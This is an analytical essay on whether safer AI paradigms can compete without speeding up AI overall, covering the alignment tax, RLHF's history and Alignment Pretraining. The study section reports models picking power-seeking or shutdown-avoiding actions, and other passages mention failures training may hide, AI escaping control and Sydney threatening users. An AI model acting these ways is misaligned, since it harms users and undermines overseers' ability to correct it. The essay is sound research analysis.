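# The competitiveness trap in promoting a safer AI paradigm

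## The argument and the terms it needs

The competitiveness trap is a problem for people who want AI built more safely than companies build it now. A safer kind of AI will replace the existing kind only if companies make it and customers use it, and neither is likely unless it works about as well. But making it work that well means doing research into more capable AI, which many of these people had hoped to slow down.

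Suppose a small company builds a model whose internal workings its engineers can read, but the model needs ten times as much computing power as an ordinary one to reach the same ability. Customers try it and go back to the ordinary model. If the company stops there, its design protects nobody. It could instead raise money, hire strong engineers and reduce the computing power needed from ten times the ordinary amount to twice. But some of their techniques will also work in ordinary models, investors will take notice, and larger companies will hurry to stay ahead. The world will then have a safer product on the market but less time to prepare for the dangerous ones.

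### Paradigms and the alignment tax

A *paradigm* here is a basic way of building AI systems: the architecture (how the network is laid out), the training objective, and how people use the finished system. The prevailing paradigm in 2026 is the large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text, then train further by rewarding good results, and increasingly run as an agent that carries out long tasks. A *safer paradigm* is one expected to produce systems that are easier to understand, correct or trust at the same level of capability. That expectation may be wrong, and there is little evidence to check it against when nobody has yet run the design at scale. *Steering* means deliberately trying to change which paradigm the field adopts, as opposed to making the prevailing one safer. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability any developer has reached at a given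 time.

The cost of safety is usually called the *alignment tax*. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the online forum's reference pages, defines it as how much more it costs to build an aligned AI system than an unaligned one. A system is aligned, roughly, if it is trying to do what people want of it. The tax includes extra money, developer time and computing power, as well as lost performance. At one extreme the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, alignment destroys all of the performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the truth probably lies somewhere between. The tax can also be negative if the safer system is the better one, and several of the hopes for escaping the trap depend on that possibility.

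The idea is older than today's chatbots. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He framed the worry as one of delay in the article's title, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) *Alignment tax* also lists a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that studied alignment through experiments on language models. In a talk titled *Current work in AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) explained how the tax fits into a strategy.

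Christiano saw two ways of responding to the tax. One is to be willing to accept it. A company might hold a system back for months until it has finished making it safe, even though a competitor is already selling something similar, or a government might require every company to do so. The other is to reduce the tax until accepting it takes little will. LessWrong's summary divides this second response into two kinds of work. Researchers can advance algorithms that are easy to align, or they can make the algorithms everyone already uses easier to align. Steering is work of the first kind, while most of the safety work at the large AI companies is of the second.

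In practice the two responses combine. A steering effort only has to reduce the tax to a level that developers and buyers would tolerate, not to zero. That level depends on what they are competing over.

### Three kinds of competitiveness

"Competitive" can mean several things, and *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three of them. A system is *performance-competitive* to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, *cost-competitive* to the extent that it costs less to build or run, and *date-competitive* to the extent that it can exist sooner, or not much later.

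He imagined date mattering most in a world where the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that takes 100 days longer to build its system loses, even if that system is twice as capable at half the price. The clearest case for cost is an economy that fills up over decades with billions of AI workers, where being first hardly matters and the designs that spread are those that do good work cheaply. For performance, he imagined factions in a long, mostly cold conflict, where each needs the shrewdest AI advisers it can get and price matters little.

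The same safety proposal can be competitive enough in one of these worlds but not in another. Kokotajlo's example was a modification that makes an AI avoid having large effects on the world. He judged it cheap and reasonably quick to develop. He thought the modified AI would be useless for advising a head of state, because that job requires having large effects, but good enough for most jobs in an ordinary economy. So a claim that some safer paradigm "cannot compete" is incomplete without saying what it would compete against.

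Kokotajlo then applied the distinction to a broader reason for pessimism. If aligned systems have to compete with unaligned ones, at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by cutting corners that the aligned ones will not. He answered that this advantage may be small, in which case it decides the outcome only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. Whether competition is that intense is an empirical question, and the answer varies by market.

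### The argument in five premises

With these terms the trap can be written as an argument.

1. Buyers and developers choose AI systems mainly on performance, cost and date, because much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on other people.
2. So a safer paradigm displaces its rivals only if its shortfall lies within a *tolerated gap*, the largest shortfall in capability at which buyers or developers would still choose the safer system.
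3. Getting within that gap takes work at the frontier.
4. That work speeds up AI in general, through *spillover* (capability gains that rivals obtain from it), through the investment it attracts, and through rivals' responses.
5. The speed-up costs more safety than the new paradigm brings.

Premise 1 treats unsafe AI as something like pollution. This holds for harms that the buyer cannot see at the time of purchase, or that land mostly on third parties, and those include the catastrophic ones. It is plainly false of some other failures, because a company whose chatbot insults customers or invents refund policies bears the harm itself and will pay to stop it. Cold Takes, the blog of the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky, reports that people conclude from this that "the market takes care of it", because a product has to be safe to be viable, though Karnofsky disagrees.

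Premise 2 follows from premise 1 once "mainly" is given a number. That number can change. A law that bans or taxes the unsafe rival widens the gap that buyers will accept, and a frightening accident might too. The size of that gap today depends on how buyers behave.

Premise 3 looks obvious for a *substitute*, a system meant to replace existing AI, but much less obvious for a *complement*, a safer system that people use alongside existing AI. For example, a complement that checks another system's work may be useful even while it is much weaker than that system.

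Premise 4 is hard to deny outright, and people usually dispute the size of the effect. The engineers in the opening example might find a better way to filter training data, which every developer could use, or a way to make their own unusual architecture run faster, which perhaps nobody else could use. The effect also depends on how soon competitors would have found the same method. If they would have found it a month later, the discovery speeds AI up by a month at most.

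The word "trap" depends on premise 5. Let *b* be the reduction in the chance of catastrophe if the safer paradigm takes over, *p* the probability that the work brings this about, and *c* the increase in the chance of catastrophe from the speed-up. Then the work does net harm only when

*c* > *p* × *b*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover by the safer paradigm would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that the work has a one-in-five chance of achieving it. The expected benefit is 2 points, so a speed-up is worth accepting if it adds 1 point of risk but not if it adds 3. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 4 but rejects premise 5 has found a downside to safer AI, but no reason to stop the work. They do have a reason to keep *c* small.

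The world bears *c* whether or not the safer paradigm succeeds, but gets *b* only if it does. A project that gets most of the way to competitiveness and then runs out of money produces the acceleration and none of the safety. Whether the inequality holds therefore depends heavily on *p*, and the sceptics' main claim is that *p* is small.

### Whether steering is worth trying

Much of the general case against steering comes from an online exchange in 2025. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, had ranked developing safer AI technology first on a list of priorities. If the leading companies had an alternative to switch to, he argued, they would find it easier to take signs of misalignment in their current systems seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that it seemed very hard to make such an alternative competitive enough, and that he had other hopes that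 seemed more achievable and would also help a lot. He doubted that anyone could choose the next paradigm on grounds of safety, but he was not predicting that the present one would last forever.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel agreed and generalised the point. He distrusts one response to technologies that harm the public but are very profitable for their users. Instead of reducing the harm, adding safeguards, or banning or regulating the technology, people try to invent a fundamentally different one that does the same job slightly less competitively. He thinks they overestimate how much anyone can influence the course of technology, and that the strategy attracts support because it sounds good. He credits the market for the cases where a harmless substitute did win. Plastic billiard balls were developed partly out of concern for elephants, but they replaced ivory ones because they were far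 cheaper. On climate change, he argued that deploying nuclear power or acting on the climate directly had a far better record than inventing a new energy source, which led to a dispute about how much solar power has achieved.

Nuclear power has displaced a great deal of coal, but nobody has yet cooled the planet on purpose, so the comparison is weak on direct intervention. Other participants in the exchange offered counterexamples. Early explosives went off by accident, but armies used them because they had no alternative until advances in chemistry produced explosives that were both stable and effective. Governments have also forced people to stop using leaded petrol and asbestos. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he meant only technologies that work on a different principle, were developed on purpose, and replaced a rival while still somewhat worse than it. Very few cases fit that description.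 It may be too narrow to be a fair test, since anyone promoting a safer paradigm would welcome that paradigm becoming the better one.

A more modest version of the objection also came up and is harder to answer: even if steering can work, the same effort does more good in mitigation, safeguards and rules. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a plan in this spirit, called Bumpers. According to the post, building AI on a deep understanding of how it works could easily take many years, and with little regulation and strong competition, nobody can count on having that long. The plan is instead to work with early AGI systems largely as they are, on the hypothesis that developers can detect serious misalignment when it occurs.

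The case for steering begins with a doubt about that hypothesis. Companies make current models safer by provoking bad behaviour, penalising it and rewarding something better. Cold Takes grants that this works well as far as anyone can tell, but the training acts on behaviour that people can recognise as bad, so it may remove the visible failures and leave those that evaluators miss. As systems take on work that people cannot easily check, more of the failures may be hidden, and a fix that worked in a weak model could fail without warning in a strong one. If so, the good record of mitigation with other technologies is a poor guide. Engineers made cars and medicines safer over decades of accidents, and they could try again after each one, which might not be possible if an AI escapes human control.

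On this view, steering is insurance against the patches failing, so its value depends on how likely they are to fail. It can be worth having even when no company is using it. Demski wanted an alternative so that companies could turn to it once the warning signs became serious, when they would presumably tolerate a wider gap than they do now. This raises *p* somewhat, but the sceptics' difficulty remains, because a company that wants to switch in an emergency needs something that already nearly works.

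### Turning a compute multiple into a delay

Researchers often express the handicap of a safer design as a *compute multiple*, *k*, meaning that the design needs *k* times as much computing power as an ordinary one to reach the same capability. Policymakers and companies tend to think of the gap in months. Converting *k* to months requires only one more quantity.

That quantity comes from *effective compute*. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because better algorithms and data get more out of each unit of it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, defines effective compute as the amount of training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a lab doubles its computing power and halves the amount it needs for a given result, its effective compute rises fourfold.

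Let effective compute at the frontier grow by a factor *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is *E* × *g*^*t*, where *E* is its level today. Suppose the developers of the safer design have the same budget and the same general improvements as everyone else. Because of the handicap, their design performs like an ordinary one with only 1/*k* of the effective compute. It matches today's frontier after a delay *d* that satisfies

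*E* × *g*^*d* / *k* = *E*.

Hence *g*^*d* = *k*, and taking logarithms gives

***d* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*).**

With *g* = 10, chosen for easy arithmetic, a design that needs twice the compute is 0.30 years (about 3.6 months) behind, and one that needs a hundred times the compute is two years behind. The second design's compute handicap is fifty times larger, but its delay is less than seven times longer because delay grows with the logarithm of the handicap.

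The real value of *g* is uncertain, mostly because software progress is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. For software, Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying the two rates gives a *g* of about 50, with a plausible range of 10 to 250. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for compute and a more conservative one for algorithms, 2 to 6 times a year, which makes *g* 10 to 30.

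| Yearly growth *g* | Where it comes from | Delay at *k* = 2 | Delay at *k* = 10 | Delay at *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Illustration; also the low end of both estimates | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 30 | High end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 50 | Best guess, Epoch AI | 2.1 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 250 | High end, Epoch AI | 1.5 months | 5 months | 10 months |

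*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an even higher estimate. It estimates that the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for compute growth, a hundredfold handicap would amount to 10 to 13 months of progress.

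Growth may also have sped up recently. METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before, and that AI's own contribution to research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If the doubling is real and applies to the logarithm of effective compute, then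 *g* becomes *g* squared and every delay in the table halves, so the 14 months at *k* = 100 become 7.

Faster progress makes safer designs more date-competitive, but it doesn't narrow the performance gap. A design with a hundredfold handicap always has a hundredth of the frontier's effective compute, however fast both are growing. Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many benchmarks, has been rising by 14 points a year. If that rise corresponds to *g* = 50, a design with *k* = 100 trails by about 16 points. At double the pace, it would still trail by about 16 points, but would reach the frontier's current score in half the time. A buyer comparing the two products on the same day would see that gap however short the delay.

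The formula leaves out running costs. It also assumes that the safer design improves as fast as its rivals, which may be too optimistic, because many software improvements are made for ordinary models and may not carry over. In the worst case, the design improves only through extra compute, at 5-fold a year, while the frontier improves 50-fold. The multiple then rises tenfold every year, so a design that starts at *k* = 2 reaches 20 a year later. The multiple would also rise, though more slowly, if only the leading companies had AI systems good enough to speed up research. Premise 3 is therefore more demanding than it first looks, because staying within the tolerated gap requires work at the frontier for as long as the frontier moves.

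*k* can also change as models grow. The best evidence comes from the last change of paradigm in language modelling, when the transformer, the architecture behind today's models, replaced the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to that switch. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer at a training budget of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at a budget thirty times larger. With *g* = 50, those multiples mean delays of under 6 months and 10 months respectively, and frontier budgets are many millions of times larger than either. Epoch AI warns that extrapolating that far is risky, and a new design could equally well start badly and scale better than its rivals. A multiple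 from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Settling the question would take a training run close to the frontier, which is the kind of work the advocates of a safer paradigm had hoped to avoid.

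## Training on human feedback: an alignment method that became the product

Alignment researchers took reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from a safety proposal to near-universal use. The method trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Researchers worried about AI risk did much of the early work on it between 2017 and 2022, and companies then used it to build ChatGPT and its competitors. RLHF changed the training objective, which is part of what makes a paradigm, so its adoption is a test of the competitiveness trap whose outcome is at least partly known.

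### How RLHF works

After pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model predicts what comes next in a text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because web pages often do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

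The team began by training GPT-3 to imitate good answers that about 40 contractors had written to prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning and uses no reinforcement learning.

Next they collected comparisons. The contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. From rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score *r*. The training assumes that a larger difference in score makes a person more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer:

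P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. Without a restraint, the model would drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the training maximises

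*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the supervised model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody has to read the answers during this step, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a much larger amount of training.

### Why alignment researchers wanted it

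In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rate highest. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct.

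In the longer term, he hoped to use more elaborate schemes in which AI systems help people do the judging. Those schemes also require a model to learn from expensive human judgements, which most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought impractical. He used RLHF to show that it could work, so that people would take an interest in the harder problems that followed.

The first experiments trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Language models came next but proved too weak. A prototype Christiano built in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who then started a larger team on the problem, later recalled that the researchers struggled to get language models to obey instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger". *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) repeats that recollection in a history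 of how alignment researchers advanced AI capabilities. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism.

Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, led the scaling from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Ngo, he justified it in significant part by its value for alignment research, which needed a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company. Safety researchers were therefore already divided over premise 3 of the trap, that a competitive safer system requires frontier work, before anyone had a product to sell.

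### What the 2022 comparison showed

The best-known result about InstructGPT is that contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

The larger model in OpenAI's comparison was plain GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues state that it shares an architecture with InstructGPT and that the two differ only in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data. When Ngo quotes OpenAI's announcement, however, he adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If it had, reinforcement learning would have beaten imitation with a model less than a hundredth of the size. The confusion probably comes from the paper's opening chart, which compares every model, including plain GPT-3, with a supervised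 175-billion-parameter model.

The famous comparison credits reinforcement learning with gains that partly came from imitation. Comparisons between the full-size models separate the two effects better. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of the time against plain GPT-3, 71% against GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples, and 73% against the supervised baseline. If the reward model's formula also holds for comparisons between whole models, an 85% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1.7, and 73% to about 1.0. By this rough estimate, reinforcement learning produced somewhat more than half of the total improvement and imitation produced the rest.

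All of these figures measure how well the models pleased raters, which is what they were trained to do. Ngo relays a warning from the AI evaluator Beth Barnes that the hundredfold figure probably reflects overfitting to the raters, and he later conceded that correcting for this could bring the figure "a long way down". Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for overfitting. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had supplied it, though both groups came from the same agencies.

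The evidence on safety was more mixed. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one benchmark. On a set of tasks, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on bias. It also got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They removed most of this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last step of training.

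### From safety research to chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Ngo, who worked there at the time, it descended from InstructGPT and from WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some of his colleagues had presented WebGPT as an alignment project, reasoning that a model that can look things up will be more honest. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any consumer application before it.

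Irving helped bring the method to DeepMind when he moved there from OpenAI. He argued that language alone could take AI a long way, and in 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Sparrow went on to influence Gemini, Google's main line of models.

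Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which followed a similar course. In its first paper, Askell and colleagues (2021) set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. A second paper applied RLHF to such an assistant, the predecessor of Claude. Later work replaced some of the human raters with AI.

These histories show that spillover happened, but not how much. Irving's move gave a rival lab technical knowledge, and it also changed DeepMind's view of which research was worth doing, because its leaders had been sceptical of language models without a body or a simulated world to act in. A safety researcher can change a new employer's priorities in this way without revealing any technical secrets.

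### How much did RLHF speed things up?

Christiano thinks RLHF contributed very little to ChatGPT's success. In early 2023 he argued that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF and that cruder fixes could close much of the remaining gap. He attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to ordinary users, making it easy to try, and releasing it when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also argued that if RLHF had mattered more commercially, other people would have developed it anyway.

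His second argument is about an *overhang*, a stock of unused potential that people can exploit quickly once they notice it. Without RLHF, the public and investors would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and then faster and more abrupt. That would be a bad trade if most useful safety work happens late, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

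Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in comments on Christiano's post. He saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he estimated that ChatGPT's effect on the industry was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He said that in the year and a half after GPT-3, no other lab had set up its own RLHF process except Anthropic, whose staff overlapped with OpenAI's. He took this to suggest that the method would not have arrived when it did without the alignment researchers. Christiano rightly replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3.

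Christiano's and Habryka's numerical estimates were closer than their views had sounded. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly towards general AI and because he gave some weight to a much larger effect on the race between Microsoft and Google. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

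The release date of GPT-4 provides a check on Habryka's upper figure. Christiano expected the public to become widely aware of language models by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released it about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought that awareness forward by at most about 15 weeks, and probably sped up powerful AI by less. But OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so this limit applies to the effect of ChatGPT's launch and not to the effect of RLHF as a whole.

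Ngo's reply, more than three years later, mainly criticizes how safety researchers reasoned. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he objects that almost any capability work could pass as safety work, because people chose which input to AI progress to accelerate and assumed that something else would hold the rest back. "Someone else would do it anyway" was also a weak excuse, since that person was usually another alignment researcher. Irving, Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues did much of the early RLHF work at all three companies.

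This criticism weakens the replacement argument more than the overhang argument. Ngo says overhang reasoning has aged badly, since many safety researchers now expect AI to speed up its own software development even if hardware grows slowly. One commenter on his post points out that earlier progress still means fewer chips exist when that happens, which makes the transition slower at any given level of capability. Another answers that AI now looks likely to start speeding up its own development just as hardware investment is rising most steeply, which would make the past acceleration about as badly timed as possible. Neither side has produced a calculation that settles this.

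Christiano's defence that other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway implies that doing it early did little harm, but also little good. When a commenter raised this, Christiano answered that most research has its effect by making something happen sooner and in a different way. That is reasonable, but anyone who counts the safety benefit of an earlier start has to count the commercial benefit too.

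### Evidence that would decide between them

The cleanest test of RLHF's importance would be to train two chatbots from the same base model at equal cost, one only to imitate good dialogues and the other with RLHF. Experimenters would give comparable groups of users the same interface, then record how many came back and how often each chatbot did something that would embarrass its maker. Christiano would be right about ChatGPT if people returned to both chatbots about equally often and both were safe enough to sell, while Habryka would be right if the imitation-only chatbot was unsellable.

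The historical evidence only approximates this. OpenAI had two similar models in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the second used reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting real but modest differences between them. But the earlier model also depended on human feedback, because it was trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The two models may also have had different training data.

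Habryka preferred the example of Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. He took Sydney as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, and called it economically unviable. Ngo cites it for the same purpose. However, an outside writer had inferred that Sydney lacked RLHF. Another commenter on Christiano's post thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

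Sydney does show that average scores can miss a chatbot's worst answers. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares a great deal about those answers, especially when users are trying to provoke them. RLHF could improve typical answers only slightly and still make a chatbot fit to release by preventing the ones that would cause a scandal. The 73% win rate over the supervised model doesn't measure this, because it comes from ordinary customer prompts.

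Testing the claim that others would have developed RLHF soon anyway would require company records from 2020 to 2022 showing whether teams with no interest in alignment were already planning something similar. Given the public evidence, the most defensible position is that RLHF contributed substantially to the quality of early chatbots and brought powerful AI forward by somewhere between days and a few months.

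### When safety pays for itself

RLHF is the standard example of a *negative alignment tax*, in which making a system safer also makes it more useful. Companies need no persuading to adopt such a method, because their products would be worse without it. The method is therefore close to ideal for satisfying premise 2, which requires a safer system to stay within the tolerated gap.

Whether RLHF is an alignment method that became the product depends on what counts as alignment. Its raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. Customers pay for a system that follows instructions, while refusing a dangerous request makes the system less useful to the person asking. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. So the alignment tax was negative for a set of goals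 that consisted largely of usefulness. Training only to avoid harm might well have had a positive tax.

The worry that training removes only visible failures applies to RLHF too. Christiano accepts that some bad outputs look fine, but he argues that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study what it hides. He adds that without RLHF, companies would use cruder fixes with the same drawback. Both points seem right, but neither shows that RLHF removes the failures people can't see.

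A negative tax also worsens the problem in premise 4. Every company adopts such a method without being asked because it improves their products, and better products bring in users, revenue and investment. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, considers this basically inevitable. He argues in a comment on Ngo's post that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will speed up commercialisation.

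### A method built to cost little

A small positive tax might then be preferable, if companies would still accept it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a candidate method in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that language models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or rebel. They therefore invented documents in which AI systems face a tempting opportunity to misbehave and decline it, and added them to the pretraining data. The documents ranged from news articles to science fiction and made up about 1% of the data.

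The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the documents about AI in the training data. They then tested each model on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The documents covered about two-thirds of these scenarios, and the team held back the rest to see whether the effect would carry over.

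| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back situations | Average capability score after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 45% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the first figure from 45% to 51% but had no effect on the held-back questions. The benefit of the good examples also persisted through the later stages of training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added good examples.

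The capability scores are averages over seven standard tests. They fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when Tice and colleagues added the documents, a loss the team describes as minimal. Losses on some individual tests were larger. On a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, where guessing would score 50%, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were included throughout training. Adding them only near the end reduced that loss but lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge by about 6 points. The team could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

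The alignment result also has limits. Choosing between two written options is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do over a long task, and the models were far behind the frontier. The documents also did not prevent a known problem in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave more broadly.

Still, the method's tradeoffs are nearly the opposite of RLHF's. It reduces measured performance slightly, needs little extra computing power and no new architecture, and gives rivals almost nothing that would make their models more capable. If it works at scale, the added risk from speeding up AI (*c* in the trap's inequality) would be close to zero. It is unclear whether a company would give up even 2 points on its benchmarks for a benefit that customers cannot see.

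### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic has turned the argument for doing safety research on capable models into a company strategy. In a 2021 paper, it said that most alignment research had been theoretical or had used very specialised systems, which was understandable because highly capable general-purpose AI had not existed. Now that large language models did exist, it wrote in a passage Ngo quotes, "we think it's time to tackle alignment directly".

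Ngo finds this close to absurd, because Anthropic had to build a capable assistant before it had anything to align, rather than making an existing assistant safer. He also notes that staff sometimes cite the research itself as the reason and at other times the need to beat OpenAI or China. These reasons justify different behaviour, since a company that wants only a good research subject can stay slightly behind its rivals and delay its releases, while one that wants to win cannot.

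According to Amodei, Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it for fear of accelerating the race. Ngo gives the company credit for this. One commenter on his post wonders whether it was a mistake, since Claude might otherwise have become the household name and given Anthropic far more public and political influence. Holding back reduced the acceleration for a while, but a rival released a chatbot anyway and gained the influence that Anthropic might have used for safety.

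Marks offers a more modest defence of working there. He hopes each generation of AI will be safe enough not to take over and useful enough to help make the next one safe. On that plan, small improvements to current models matter a great deal, and someone has to make them where the models are. He points out that today's systems do much less damage than they could and still produce reasoning people can roughly follow, and he thinks safety work has probably helped.

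Yet Marks's argument does not depend on Anthropic winning. He thinks that working to accelerate a favoured AI developer is very unlikely to be the best option for someone trying to improve the world, and he would be glad for every developer to know about his research. He admits that he now publishes less of it, partly because some of the research also makes models more commercially valuable.

The main criticism is that the strategy helps create the conditions that justify it. Ngo argues that Amodei's push to scale language models at OpenAI did much to start the race that Anthropic now says it must stay in. Each company can correctly say that it would be worse to leave the frontier to the others, but together they move the frontier faster. An agreement to slow down together would remove that excuse, but no company can reach one alone.

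Anthropic's defenders can reply that the race would have started anyway, with fewer people in it who cared about safety. That may be true, but it is hard to test and suits the company's commercial interests. The reply would be more convincing if Anthropic named in advance the evidence that would lead it to stop. Ngo similarly thinks individuals should state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs change.

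### What RLHF implies for premises 3 and 4

The record supports premise 3, but less simply than the argument suggests. RLHF worked on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest of its day, but the more ambitious methods it was supposed to lead to needed larger models. Christiano expected schemes such as having AI systems debate each other to start working with fairly small versions of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers who plan to stop well short of the frontier should allow for errors of that size.

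The kind of effect that premise 4 describes clearly occurred. The method spread to every leading company through publications and people changing jobs, and it improved the products that brought in the money. Estimates of the time lost as a result are small, from Christiano's few days for his own work to Habryka's 16 weeks for ChatGPT.

In the trap's inequality, *c* > *p* × *b*, the weak point is usually *p*, the probability that the safer method takes over, but for RLHF it turned out to be about 1. Whether the inequality holds therefore depends on *b*, how much RLHF's adoption reduced catastrophic risk. Christiano believes RLHF made research on the harder problems easier. Ngo says the next step, a principled way for people to check what AI systems do, essentially never came. If Ngo is right, *b* is small, and even a few weeks of acceleration may have outweighed it.

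## Language-model agents: the case for speeding up a safer design

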